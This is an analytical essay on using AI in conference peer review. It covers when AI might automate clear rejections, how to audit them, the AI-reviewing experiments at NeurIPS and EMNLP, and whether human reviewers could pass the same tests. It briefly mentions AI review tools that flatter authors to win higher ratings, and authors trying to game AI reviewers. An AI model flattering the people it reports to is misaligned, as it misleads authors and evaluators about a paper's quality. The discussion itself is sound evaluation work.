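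Clear rejections are hard to identify from an AI's verdicts. When Tan and colleagues asked GPT-5-mini directly for decisions, it recommended accepting 2,166 of the 2,246 papers that ICLR had rejected. Some newer models are too harsh and give low ratings even to award-winning papers. A clear rejection therefore has to be defined as a paper near the bottom of the AI's ranking, rather than any paper the AI would reject.

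With that definition, clear rejections seem safer to automate than acceptances, mainly because authors may try to fool the AI. An author who fools an AI that can accept papers gets a publication, while fooling one that can only reject them leads to a human review, which may still end in rejection. Automating rejections would also save more work, since conferences reject far more papers than they accept.

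The counterargument is that a wrong rejection does more harm to the author, though how much more depends on the reason for it. A rejection is easiest to defend if the author can check the reason, such as an invented reference or a false step in a proof. The Alignment journal is considering automatically returning submissions with significant, verifiable problems, but letting authors bypass the check. An author who thinks the AI is wrong could then get a human reader without waiting for an appeal.

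If an AI rejects papers solely because it ranks them low, its rejections need an audit. If experts read 59 randomly chosen papers that the AI had rejected and thought none of them deserved a place, the organisers could be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of its rejections did. But experts would probably want to accept a few papers from any set of rejections, as second committees did at NeurIPS. The organisers should therefore mix in papers that people rejected at the same stage, without telling the experts which are which, and compare how often the experts would accept papers from each group.

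Letting AI decide clear acceptances would be easier to justify under another part of He and colleagues' plan, which would certify sound papers year-round and let people choose separately which ones get talks, posters and awards. A paper certified by mistake would mislead readers, but it wouldn't take a better paper's place.

### The experiments at NeurIPS and EMNLP

Two conferences ran experiments with AI reviewing in 2026, and neither has reported results yet. The randomised experiment at NeurIPS tests whether an AI assistant helps reviewers write better reviews. The organisers also keep anonymised logs of reviewers' conversations with the AI, so they may learn whether reviewers ask it to explain a paper or to judge it.

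The main measure is the area chairs' ratings of the reviews, and such ratings tend to be higher for longer reviews. In the ICML trial, each extra 1,000 characters was associated with a rating 0.20 points higher on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5. Reviews under the permissive policy scored 0.08 points higher than those under the ban, and adjusting for length halved that difference. If AI help makes reviews longer at NeurIPS, the ratings may overstate how useful it is.

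EMNLP, a leading conference on language processing, shows AI reviews only to authors who have opted in, and only after they have responded to their human reviews. According to the University of Texas at Austin's *Assessing the Quality of AI-Generated Peer Reviews at EMNLP 2026* (2026), the aim is to compare the usefulness and factual accuracy of reviews from different AI tools. Authors answer an anonymous, voluntary survey that has no effect on decisions.

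Authors know their own papers well, so they are good at spotting factual mistakes in a review, but they are less reliable judges of its overall quality. Slides from the NeurIPS 2025 session describe an experiment in which authors rated reviews more highly when they were positive. A tool that flatters authors could therefore do well in the EMNLP survey.

Both experiments study AI in an advisory role. The NeurIPS experiment may show whether AI helps reviewers, and the EMNLP experiment may show which tools write reviews that authors find accurate. Neither tests whether an AI's verdict on a paper would be right. UC Davis' *Fighting Fire with Fire* recommends journal pilots that would come closer to testing this, because they would measure speed, the accuracy of decisions, and the treatment of novel or risky work.

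### Whether people could pass the same tests

One objection is that human committees never had to pass such a test and might fail it. Kim and colleagues cite an experiment at a major machine learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a flaw that researchers had planted. King and Worthington found AI reviews better than those of well-paid experts on every measure they could construct. If conferences demand proof only from AI, they may keep the worse system for years, which would harm authors and readers.

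Some of the proposed requirements for AI reviewers don't compare them with human reviewers. Baumann and colleagues want AI reviewers that authors can't easily game, but they don't say how easily authors can game human reviewers. A fairer rule would be that rewriting a paper must not raise its AI scores more than its human scores. Researchers could test this by giving original and rewritten papers to both kinds of reviewer. Requirements for diversity should also compare AI reviews with human ones, particularly now that human reviews are becoming more alike.

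The objection has less force against the trials, because neither design requires the AI to be perfect. A consistency experiment compares the AI with a second human committee, and the 5-point margin allows the AI to do slightly worse. In a randomised trial, the same experts judge both sets of decisions.

Conferences still have reason to require somewhat more of an AI than of a committee. A careless area chair affects about 15 papers, while a flaw in a model that decides every paper affects them all. The damage may also be hard to undo, because a conference that stops recruiting thousands of reviewers will struggle to bring them back. These risks justify starting with a small share of papers and keeping the human committee running, but they don't justify requiring an error rate that no committee has achieved.

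Conferences could also test human reviewers more. Wang and colleagues would check both human and AI criticisms before they count towards a decision. A blind panel set up to audit AI rejections could read a few hundred human rejections each year as well. The conference would then know how many good papers its own committee turns away, and an AI would have to turn away fewer.
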